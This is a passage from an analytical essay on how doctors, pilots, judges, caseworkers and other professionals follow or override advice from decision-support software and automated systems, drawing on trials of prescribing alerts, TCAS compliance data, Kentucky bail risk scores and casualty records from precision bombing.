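In the reminder trials that Kwan and colleagues pooled, gains were 4.8 points larger where doctors had to give a reason for refusing, but that requirement wasn't randomly assigned. Meeker and colleagues randomly assigned this requirement in a 2016 JAMA trial on antibiotic prescribing for colds and other acute respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. All 248 clinicians, from 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, received education about the guidelines.

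For 18 months, each practice also had between none and three further interventions. One was "accountable justification", in which a clinician who ordered an antibiotic had to type a reason into the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the record stated that no justification had been given. In "peer comparison", clinicians received a monthly email with their rate of inappropriate prescribing, which told them whether they were a "top performer". The third intervention suggested other treatments. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing when the interventions ended and a year later:

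| Intervention | At the end of the 18 months | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Education only | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions ended with prescribing rates about eight percentage points lower than those who received only education. Prescribing also fell a lot in the control group, and after subtracting that fall, Meeker and colleagues estimated the effect of justification at seven points. A university press release by Hedt and Gersema, *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, reports an effect of 16 to 18 points "in comparison to the control group", but these figures are falls from the rates before the trial. They can't be differences from the control group, because its own rate was only 14.2%.

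The pilot for this trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows why results need to be compared with a control group. The rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the researchers could not link the fall to any of the three interventions. Education may have caused it, or the clinicians may have prescribed more carefully because they knew they were in a study.

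Seven points is a good result for such a cheap intervention. It is also close to a measure of rule-following, because the count includes only diagnoses for which the guidelines advise against antibiotics. A clinician could still have avoided the count by recording a different diagnosis.

A year after the requirement to write a reason ended, the gap between the justification group and the control group had shrunk from 8.1 points to 1.6, a difference that could have been chance. The peer comparison group's rate was still clearly below the control group's. The researchers suggest that the effect of peer comparison lasted longer because it did not depend on prompts in the record, and that careful prescribing may have become part of how these doctors saw themselves. Having to write a reason apparently made clinicians less willing to prescribe antibiotics but did not change their views about when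 patients need them. Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up, suggested keeping the interventions permanently. That may be sensible, but 18 months is too short to tell whether clinicians would eventually start pasting in a stock reason.

The requirement probably works because other people can read the reason. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a weaker requirement. Doctors who ordered an anti-inflammatory painkiller for a patient on the blood thinner warfarin saw either an ordinary passive warning or one they had to answer. Those who had to answer were no more likely to drop the order. A review of trials in children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, found that accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate antibiotic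 prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

### Accountability and automation bias

A required reason makes people answer for refusing the machine's advice. Making them answer for getting the decision right instead should encourage them to check the machine, which would lower w rather than raise it. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) proposed this remedy for excessive trust in automation in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*.

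The errors they hoped to prevent were common. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers had told these students that the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 41% of those six, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students obeyed it 65% of the time. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it.

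The evidence on accountability is mixed. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to answer for their performance in a simulator, but this made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same association in students and pilots, and that those who felt accountable checked the automation more often. This is weak evidence that making people accountable would help, because conscientious people probably both feel accountable and check their instruments.

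Students have responded better to imposed accountability. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated task of telling friend from enemy. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80%, but not if they were accountable for their performance.

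One explanation for the difference is that airline pilots already feel accountable, since their job is to keep passengers alive, while students in a laboratory have little at stake. If so, telling doctors or judges that they are responsible for their decisions would add little. The results also suggest that an organisation should hold people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions. If people have to explain themselves only when they reject the machine's advice, the easiest way to avoid trouble is to accept it.

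### A block on a dangerous pair of drugs

The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues began a trial of a near-absolute block on prescribing the two together, with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. According to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, clinicians could get past the block only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs. In the control group, a pharmacist contacted the clinician, as usual.

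Clinicians who met the block gave up on the order in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have given up about 26 times, so the block stopped roughly 85 extra orders. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four patients was harmed.

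That is one delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether that is too many depends on how often the two drugs together would have caused serious bleeding, which the trial was too small to measure. A longer trial might have shown that the block did more good than harm, but the board could hardly justify letting patients go without urgent treatment to find out. The board had originally rejected the study because the block seemed so certain to work that it thought denying it to the control group would be unethical.

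The trial's main measure would not have revealed the problem. A clinician who did not reorder the drug within ten minutes was recorded as giving the "desired response", even if they had given up on a drug the patient urgently needed.

The warning was accurate about the interaction, but some patients need both drugs anyway. Strom gives the example of people with HIV, and about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both after the trial. Avoiding the combination is a good rule with exceptions, but a block enforces it even then. An ordinary warning does less harm in these cases because the doctor can ignore it.

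The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor, though those calls had stopped few orders in the trial. They accepted more orders for dangerous drug combinations to reduce delays.

Later reviews are more favourable to strong alerts, with reservations. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies of medication alerts of all kinds, and prescribing improved in almost all of them. It highlights unintended harm in two, the warfarin trial and a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic use around heart surgery. Doctors there may have followed the rule better and had worse results, though the timing doesn't prove that the alert caused the rise.

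According to EHRIntelligence, Powers and colleagues reviewed studies of hard stops and concluded that hard stops have an important role but need careful testing and continuous user involvement. In one of the studies, staff accepted the hard stops well, probably because the stops appeared so rarely.

### Collision orders in the cockpit

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft to locate them and estimate how soon they will be closest. If a collision seems possible, the pilots first get a general warning about the other aircraft. If the danger grows, TCAS tells them to climb, descend or level off. This instruction is called a "resolution advisory", but pilots must obey it. An order to climb or descend normally calls for 1,500 feet per minute, and pilots are normally expected to respond within five seconds. TCAS rechecks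 the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the order.

When both aircraft receive orders, the two devices coordinate so that one tells its pilot to climb and the other tells its pilot to descend. A pilot who does the opposite of the order therefore flies towards the other aircraft's escape route.

This happened over Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev passenger jet carrying mostly children and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same altitude. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction while the Boeing's crew followed the one from TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The controller did not know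 what instructions TCAS had issued, and the rules at the time did not make clear enough which instruction took priority.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, then stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and dispatchers, the exception is when obeying would put the aircraft in worse danger, for example by stalling it or flying it into terrain. TCAS deserves priority because it updates faster than the controller's radar and can coordinate both aircraft. Coordination is a reason only when both aircraft receive an order, which is unusual. This happened in 172 of 1,084 encounters in the European data described below.

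### How often pilots obey

The data come from *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a report for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe. The researchers used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and found 1,176 initial orders that lasted at least eight seconds. They could assess 1,032 of them. In the main method, they counted an order as followed if the aircraft was climbing or descending at the required rate when they checked. They classed all other responses as too weak, excessive or in the opposite direction.

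Eight seconds after the order, pilots had followed it in 38% of cases. In 24% the response was too weak, in 34% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction, and in the rest the response was excessive. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, called the trend alarming.

The 38% figure overstates how often pilots disobey. A pilot in level flight needs 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute at the standard acceleration. With the five seconds allowed for reacting, a pilot who did exactly what ICAO expects would reach the required rate after 8.1 seconds and fail the test. Michalski and Drozdowski recognised this and checked again at 12 and 16 seconds. Each column of the table includes only orders that lasted at least until the time of that column's check.

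| Order | Followed at 8 seconds | At 12 seconds | At 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 21% | 14% |
| Descend | 25% | 31% | 23% |
| Level off, usually from a descent | 42% | 68% | 70% |
| Level off, usually from a climb | 44% | 58% | 58% |
| All orders assessed | 38% | 55% | 58% |

Many of the "opposite" responses were probably slow ones. At eight seconds, 315 aircraft that had been ordered to level off were moving in the opposite direction. Four seconds later, at least 119 of them had stopped doing so, even after allowing for orders that ended early. A pilot who climbs too fast has not ignored an order to climb, and if excessive responses also count as obedience, the overall rate rises to 66% at 12 seconds and 78% at 16. Excessive responses can still be dangerous, because an aircraft that overshoots can come too close to a third one.

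The results for climb and descend orders are harder to excuse. Even 16 seconds into a climb order, about half of the responses were too weak and a fifth were in the opposite direction. Selection may explain part of this. Only 42 of the 148 climb orders lasted that long, and because an order ends when the danger has passed, these may come disproportionately from encounters where the pilot responded badly. But compliance was also low at eight and 12 seconds, when more of the orders were still in force.

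Aircraft generally passed each other with more vertical distance between them when pilots followed the order correctly than when they didn't.

### Why pilots disobey

Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots don't follow the orders, so the explanations are less certain than the rates. A common explanation is that pilots ignore an order when they can see the other aircraft and think they can avoid it. American rules allow this if the pilot has definitely identified the aircraft that triggered the order, but the international pilots' association warns in FlightGlobal that the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one on the display. Seeing the other aircraft can't be the whole explanation, because pilots followed only 14% of climb orders above about 29,000 feet, where aircraft approach faster and pilots are less likely to see each other.

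Training is another possible cause. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covered some of the rarer and more demanding orders, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. Only about 5% of pilots involved in cases of disobedience had received no TCAS training in the previous five years, but the training most of them had may not have prepared them for the order they received.

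Pilots may also see many of the orders as false alarms. About 65% of the initial orders were to level off, typically because an aircraft was climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude while another flew at the next level. A pilot who already plans to level off in a few seconds may see no reason to react sharply. Doctors respond similarly to irrelevant warnings, but pilots have no right to override the order and can't be sure that the other aircraft will stay at its level.

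Airlines can prevent many of these orders. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that pilots climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before their assigned altitude, when this is safe and practical. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes a function for preventing alerts and another that connects TCAS to the autopilot. The A380 and A350 can perform the manoeuvre without any action from the pilot. Pilots have a legal duty to obey the orders, but 50 Sky Shades, an aviation news site, reports that Airbus added this capability partly out of concern that they would respond too slowly or incorrectly.

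### When compulsion helps

Compulsion gains the cases where people would have refused good advice, q(1 − r), and loses the cases where they would have refused bad advice, (1 − q)(1 − w). If it were complete, it would therefore improve on ordinary advice only when

q(1 − r) > (1 − q)(1 − w).

The hypothetical operators in the first section followed good advice 90% of the time and bad advice 60% of the time. Requiring them to follow all advice would improve compliance only if more than 80% of the advice matched the rule. If they followed bad advice only 30% of the time, the threshold would be 87.5%. A hospital whose doctors are better at rejecting bad advice therefore needs more accurate software before it requires them to follow it.

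Legitimate exceptions count against the machine in this calculation, even when it has the facts right. Drug allergy warnings are an extreme case. By Poly and colleagues' figures, replacing 100 of these warnings with absolute blocks would prevent about three wrong overrides, but also 79 that reviewers judged appropriate. The warfarin interaction was a much better candidate for a block, but legitimate exceptions were still frequent enough to end the trial.

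An appeal can make exceptions tolerable if it takes less time than the patient can safely wait. The antibiotic trial let doctors proceed as soon as they had typed a sentence, so a patient with a good reason for treatment would hardly have waited. The warfarin block left some patients waiting for days. A pilot has only seconds and can't appeal to anyone, so the exceptions have to be few enough to write into the rule beforehand and simple enough to recognise at once.

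## How judges and officials choose which advice to follow

Pilots must obey orders from a collision-avoidance system, but judges and most public officials may accept or reject the advice they get from software. The effect of this advice on rule-following therefore depends on which recommendations they reject. A judge who overrides one recommendation in five may be correcting the software's mistakes, or may be overriding it mostly for defendants of one race.

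In the second case the judge can break a rule that an average compliance rate doesn't measure, the duty to treat like cases alike. Suppose the law requires the same decision for everyone with a given risk score, and software recommends that decision. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rates at which judges follow the recommendation for two groups of defendants with the same score, and let s be the share of defendants in the first group. Overall compliance is

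C = s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₂,

and the difference in treatment is r₁ − r₂. If judges start to follow the legal standard more often for both groups, but much more often for the first, C rises and so does the gap.

A gap in how judges treat defendants with the same score may be fair, because the defendants can differ in ways the software doesn't record. People who defend discretion think judges override the advice because they have local knowledge of these differences. Critics think judges are inconsistent and apply their own habits to cases that don't differ in any relevant way. If overrides reflect local knowledge, they should produce better decisions than following the advice would, but if they reflect inconsistency, they should do no better than chance and should vary with things that ought not to matter, such as which court hears the case.

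### Kentucky's presumption about bail

In Kentucky, a pretrial officer gives each arrested person a risk score and discusses the case with a judge by phone. In 2011, the score was based on 12 yes-or-no questions and ranged from 0 to 24. A pending case, for example, added seven points. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The judge could learn the risk level but not the exact score, and then decided whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail.

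In June 2011 a new law, HB463, required judges to consider the risk level. It also created a presumption that defendants at low or moderate risk would not have to pay money bail, though judges could depart from it. The advice and the rule therefore matched, except when a judge had a good reason for an exception.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions before and after the law. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, whom the presumption did not cover. This effect is much larger than that of the typical clinical reminder, but it implies that judges still set money bail in more than half of the cases where the law presumed they would not.

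The legislature had set the cut-off far from existing practice. About 90% of cases fell under the presumption, but judges had previously spared only 32% of defendants money bail. A cut-off of 4 instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the reform, reported that bail-setting changed markedly but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. Some defendants who avoided money bail under the reform would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway. Missed court dates and new offences before trial also increased, which may have made judges more cautious. In the antibiotic trial described earlier, prescribing drifted back after doctors no longer had to give a reason, but in Kentucky the drift happened while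 the law was still in force. Albright's 15 points is an average over about two years, so the effect could have been larger at the start.

Kentucky later introduced Administrative Release, a programme that lets low-level arrestees who meet set criteria leave jail without a judge's decision. Albright (2025) found that it raised the rate of release without money bail by 50 percentage points among eligible defendants, more than tripling it. These defendants faced lesser charges than many of those covered by the 2011 law, so the two effects aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that judges' discretion accounted for much of the shortfall under that law's presumption.

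### The same score and different bail

Albright (2024) also compared about 119,000 cases involving white defendants and 23,000 involving Black defendants. The last row of the table shows the earlier rate plus the estimated effect.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% | 1.4 |
| Effect of the presumption, in points | +17.5 | +9.4 | 8.1 |
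| Implied rate after the law | 48.7% | 39.2% | 9.5 |

Judges followed the standard more often for both Black and white defendants after it became a legal presumption. Before that, they had followed it at nearly the same rate for both groups, but the rate then rose more for one group than for the other. The difference between the two increases is statistically significant, though its 95% interval is wide, from about 1 to 15 points. The gap also appears between Black and white defendants with identical scores, so differences in recorded risk don't explain it.

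If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap across all risk levels was 9.3 points, so most of it came from how judges used their discretion.

Most of the racial difference also came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with many Black defendants had responded less to the presumption for defendants of all races. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the Black share of a judge's caseload, the response was about four points smaller.

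A judge in one of these courts could therefore have treated every defendant alike and still contributed to unequal treatment across the state, because a defendant with a score of 8 was more likely to face money bail in one county than in another. This favours the inconsistency reading, but local conditions could be part of the explanation. The pattern remained when Albright accounted for crime rates, contested elections and judges' experience. It lost statistical significance when the analysis included whether a county was rural, so the apparent response to race may partly reflect a difference between urban and rural courts.

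The 2025 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* no longer includes the comparison by race among its main results, so the comparison deserves less weight than the overall effect. Even if it is right, it is a poor argument for repealing the presumption, because the law helped more Black defendants avoid money bail, and repeal would restore equality mainly by imposing money bail on more people. A better response would be to find out why some courts barely changed.

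### Why a recommendation changes decisions

Kentucky judges could already learn a defendant's risk level before the law, so new information can't explain much of the effect. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off score of 14. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The gap had already been 6.5 points before the law, because the risk label changed from "high" to "moderate" at the same score. The difference of 6.2 points estimates what the recommendation added. Some judges had probably not been using the risk levels before the law, so Albright puts the effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That is an increase of 30% to 40% from a baseline of 16%.

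Leniency also rose by about 15 points for defendants with no risk factors who were accused of minor offences. Any judge would have known they were low risk.

Albright suggests that the recommendation let judges share blame with the legislature if someone they released then committed a violent crime. This is plausible for elected judges, as Kentucky's are. But an ordinary sense of legal duty would also explain the numbers, since judges generally think they should apply the law. If duty was the reason, advisory software with no law behind it would have less influence.

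David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, cited by Albright, found that releases fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its software. The recommendations may have influenced officials' decisions, but the agency changed the software's risk predictions at the same time, so either change could explain the drop.

Evidence from judicial elections also supports the idea of cover. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rates at which defendants reoffended or missed court changed little. Judges followed the advice more before elections, but they treated defendants with similar scores differently depending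 on when they were arrested, even though an election date has no bearing on a defendant's risk.

### Whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm

A judge's overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies a court where chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so different judges saw similar defendants. This let the researchers estimate how much misconduct would have occurred if a judge had released the same number of people but had let the algorithm choose them. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the data cover one US city from October 2016.

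Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than chance. This is the strongest evidence that overrides reflect inconsistency. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the weaker judges tended to overreact to striking events.

Banning overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. A court could instead track how each judge's overrides turn out and share the results with the judge, who would rarely learn them otherwise. Measuring this reliably takes many cases, so a judge with a small caseload could look good or bad by luck.

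An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives a more favourable picture of discretion. Over 30 months from 2017, researchers randomly selected the cases in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores with a recommendation attached. At first hearings, judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a written promise to return to court. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that the assessment had little overall effect on decisions or on what arrestees did afterwards. They also found suggestive evidence that it led to more lenient decisions for women at every level of risk and stricter ones for men with high scores. Advice could therefore make treatment less equal even when its average effect is small.

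*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analysed the same experiment to compare decisions made by the judge alone, the judge with the assessment, and the assessment alone. The judge disagreed with the assessment's recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it, and in about 25% when the judge saw it. The extra agreement did not make the decisions detectably more accurate, and the recommendations alone would generally have been less accurate than the judge's decisions.

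These results conflict less than they seem to. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), the 2020 analysis looked at only one judge, who may resemble the successful 10% in the other study. The 2025 paper's simulations, based on the Dane County data, also show that the measured effect of a tool depends on how researchers assign cases. For instance, a judge who sees scores in half of all cases could begin to think differently about the rest, and the trial would then underestimate the tool's influence.

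Overrides are common elsewhere too. According to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. The courts held that the county's cash-bail system violated due process, partly because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice. As with doctors' overrides, the rate of departure alone could not have shown that the decisions were arbitrary.

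### Sentencing in Virginia

So far, a good override has meant one that predicts misconduct better than the algorithm. Judges may have aims besides prediction, as they do in Virginia, where they receive risk scores when sentencing some people convicted of felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write in a brief on Virginia and Kentucky that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

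Virginia's judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But the state had introduced risk assessment to reduce its prison population, and an abstract published by Harvard's data science initiative (HDSI, 2021) reports no net reduction in incarceration. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, also found no detectable gain in public safety. The 2019 version of that paper reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, much as Kentucky's judges came to follow the presumption less.

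Age explains part of the failure. Young people reoffend more, so being young raises the risk score. But judges have long considered young people less to blame, so they often gave young defendants lighter sentences than the score suggested.

These overrides don't fit either reading well. A judge who reduces a 19-year-old's sentence because of age is applying an older norm that conflicts with the software's aim. The judge isn't using private information, since the software already has the defendant's age, and isn't being inconsistent if every 19-year-old gets the same reduction. If the state agrees with the norm, it could remove age from the recommendation, which would make the score less accurate but the advice easier to follow. If it disagrees, it should say so in the sentencing rules.

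Albright notes that Stevenson and Doleac, too, found signs that judges were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score. No accepted sentencing principle supports that difference, so age can't excuse all of the unequal treatment.

### Stereotypes and advice about teachers

Differences between courts can produce unequal treatment even if no judge favours one group. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for a more direct cause, which they call selective adherence, where people follow advice that fits a stereotype and discount advice that doesn't.

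In the first experiment, participants received a prediction about how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow the prediction when it was unfavourable and the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

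The participants in the first two experiments were ordinary citizens. The third tested 1,345 civil servants and did not find the selective pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that this experiment followed the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also be less prone to this bias in general, or the second experiment's result may have been a fluke. The experiments show that selective adherence can happen, but they are weak evidence that it is common among officials.

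### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

The best evidence for local knowledge comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives each report a risk score. For a time, it displayed wrong scores because it miscalculated some of its inputs, including families' previous contact with child-welfare services.

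De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They found that workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so the workers weren't ignoring it. But the workers were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. This held even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. In the notation of the first section, w was lower than r, though no researcher had warned the workers to look for mistakes.

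The workers could find the correct information in other data systems, according to the summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020). They may never have noticed that a score was wrong. Even without noticing, a worker who read the family's history and judged the report about them on its merits would have departed from bad scores more often. Either way, the result depended on workers continuing to use their own sources, which the medical students with prescribing software often failed to do.

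One likely reason these workers chose their overrides better than most of the judges did is that they faced different errors. A worker can correct a score that leaves out a family's history by looking up that history. To improve on a correctly calculated score, a judge has to know something relevant that isn't in the data, and often there may be nothing more to know. An organisation could encourage staff to override when they find a factual error in the inputs, but be stricter about overrides based on a general impression of the person.

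Workers in the study followed wrong scores less often, but this doesn't prove that their final decisions were right or that children were safer. They also sent many reports with low scores for investigation. They may have done some of this to protect themselves, because the public is more likely to blame a worker for a case nobody investigated than for an unnecessary visit. Unnecessary investigations still harm the families involved.

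### Oversight of hiring and lending

Discriminatory advice is harder to catch than a factual error. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would catch it. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that was either discriminatory or designed to be fair.

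Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, according to the Commission's account of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The Commission had said earlier that participants largely ignored the advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024). Both can be true if participants followed the two systems equally rarely. Either way, the oversight failed, because participants were no more likely to reject the unfair advice than the fair advice.

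The choice of system mattered more. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, although participants' own biases still affected them. This suggests that an employer will reduce discrimination more by fixing the recommendations than by telling a manager to watch for unfair ones. Even a fair system can't guarantee fair decisions while people can choose when to follow it.

Unlike the hotline workers, who could spot a wrong family history in a single case, these overseers could not see discrimination by reviewing one application, however carefully. A recommendation to reject one woman may look entirely reasonable, and the discrimination becomes clear only when someone compares many similar men and women.

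Motivation was also a problem, since participants said in interviews after the experiment that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the advice. A bank or court that is serious about equal treatment would have to give that guidance and then check for itself whether staff follow the same advice equally often for people with similar scores from different groups. Kentucky already had the records for such a check in 2011, because its administrative data included each defendant's race, risk factors and bail decision.

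## Precision weapons and civilian casualties

Precision-guided munitions are bombs and missiles that steer themselves to a chosen aim point. They help people carry out a decision accurately, whereas the software used by judges, doctors and officials advises them on what to decide. Casualty records from wars with guided weapons are still relevant, because armed forces have a legal duty to spare civilians and these weapons make that duty easier to keep. If better tools lead people to follow rules better, civilian deaths should have fallen as air forces replaced unguided bombs with guided ones.

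Precision weapons are only loosely comparable to decision support. They don't give advice, so r and w, the chances that operators follow good and bad advice, don't apply to them. Researchers also can't randomly assign guided weapons to wars. Wars fought with more of them also had different enemies, terrain and aims, so differences in civilian casualties may have other causes.

The collateral damage estimate is the part of an air strike that most resembles decision support. According to Just Security, an online forum on security and law, American planners first check whether any civilians are within range of the blast. If so, they try to remove the danger, for instance by choosing a guided bomb, delaying the fuse so the bomb explodes inside the building, or changing the direction of attack. If civilians are still at risk, planners estimate how many the strike could kill or injure, which helps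 determine who may approve it.

### Fewer bombs per target

The usual measure of a bomb's accuracy is the radius around the aim point within which half of the bombs land. For the JDAM, a common American satellite-guided bomb, this radius was 10.3 metres in tests, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, a think tank that is sceptical of precision warfare. Conetta (2017), of the same think tank, estimates that destroying a target may now take only 2% as many weapons as it did in the Vietnam War. At that rate, an air force that once dropped 100 bombs to destroy a bridge would drop two, so far fewer bombs would hit whatever was nearby.

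Supporters of air power argue that precision weapons have made war far less dangerous for civilians. *Sanctuary from Above*, by retired US Air Force pilot Phillip Meilinger, cites an estimate of civilian deaths in Vietnam that implies air attacks killed about 150,000. Human Rights Watch found that NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 killed between 488 and 527 civilians. But the Vietnam War lasted for years and the Kosovo campaign for 78 days, so we can't tell from these totals how much of the difference was due to precision guidance.

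A better measure is how often a strike harms civilians. By Meilinger's figures, coalition aircraft carried out 5,342 strikes with major munitions in Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007, and Human Rights Watch documented civilian harm from 35 of them, or about 0.7%. The true rate is probably higher, because Human Rights Watch counts only the cases it can document. In 33 of the 35, the aircraft were helping ground troops in contact with the enemy, when crews often have to skip the usual checks. Planners had prepared only two of the 35 in advance.

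Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* reaches a similar conclusion about the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American and British aircraft dropped 29,199 bombs, nearly two thirds of them guided. In most cases the bombing did little harm to civilians, and collateral damage estimates worked well for targets that planners picked beforehand.

In Libya in 2011, NATO and its partners used only guided weapons, about 7,600 of them according to figures in The Aviationist's *Libya* (2012). They spent about 30 minutes identifying each target and estimating the danger to civilians. TIME's *How Many Innocent Civilians Did NATO Kill in Libya?* reports that Human Rights Watch examined eight incidents in which at least 72 civilians died. That is about one known death for every 106 weapons, though other deaths may have gone unrecorded.

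In *Chasing Success* (2016), a book for the US Air Force's research institute, Sarah Sewall also concludes that modern American-led air campaigns kill surprisingly few civilians by historical standards. Sewall attributes this to choices as well as technology. Political leaders tended to restrict air operations after bombs killed civilians, so the Air Force had a strong interest in preventing such deaths.

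### Accurate strikes on the wrong place

Better guidance evidently did not guarantee fewer civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which suggests that guidance was not the main influence on them. About a third of the bombs in the Kosovo campaign were guided, compared with about 65% in the Afghan war that began in 2001. Conetta (2002), in *Operation Enduring Freedom*, found that bombing killed more civilians in Afghanistan than in Kosovo, with fewer bombs. The Project on Defense Alternatives puts civilian deaths in Afghanistan at 1,100 to 1,300 by the end of 2001, more than twice the Human Rights Watch figure for Kosovo. The size of the gap is uncertain because researchers counted the dead differently in the two wars.

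Guidance brings a bomb close to its aim point but does not help if the aim point is wrong. During the invasion of Iraq, the United States launched 50 air strikes at senior Iraqi leaders and killed none of the intended targets. Human Rights Watch investigated four of these strikes and found that they killed 42 civilians. The bombs generally landed where the crews aimed them, although one in Basra seems to have missed by a few hundred metres.

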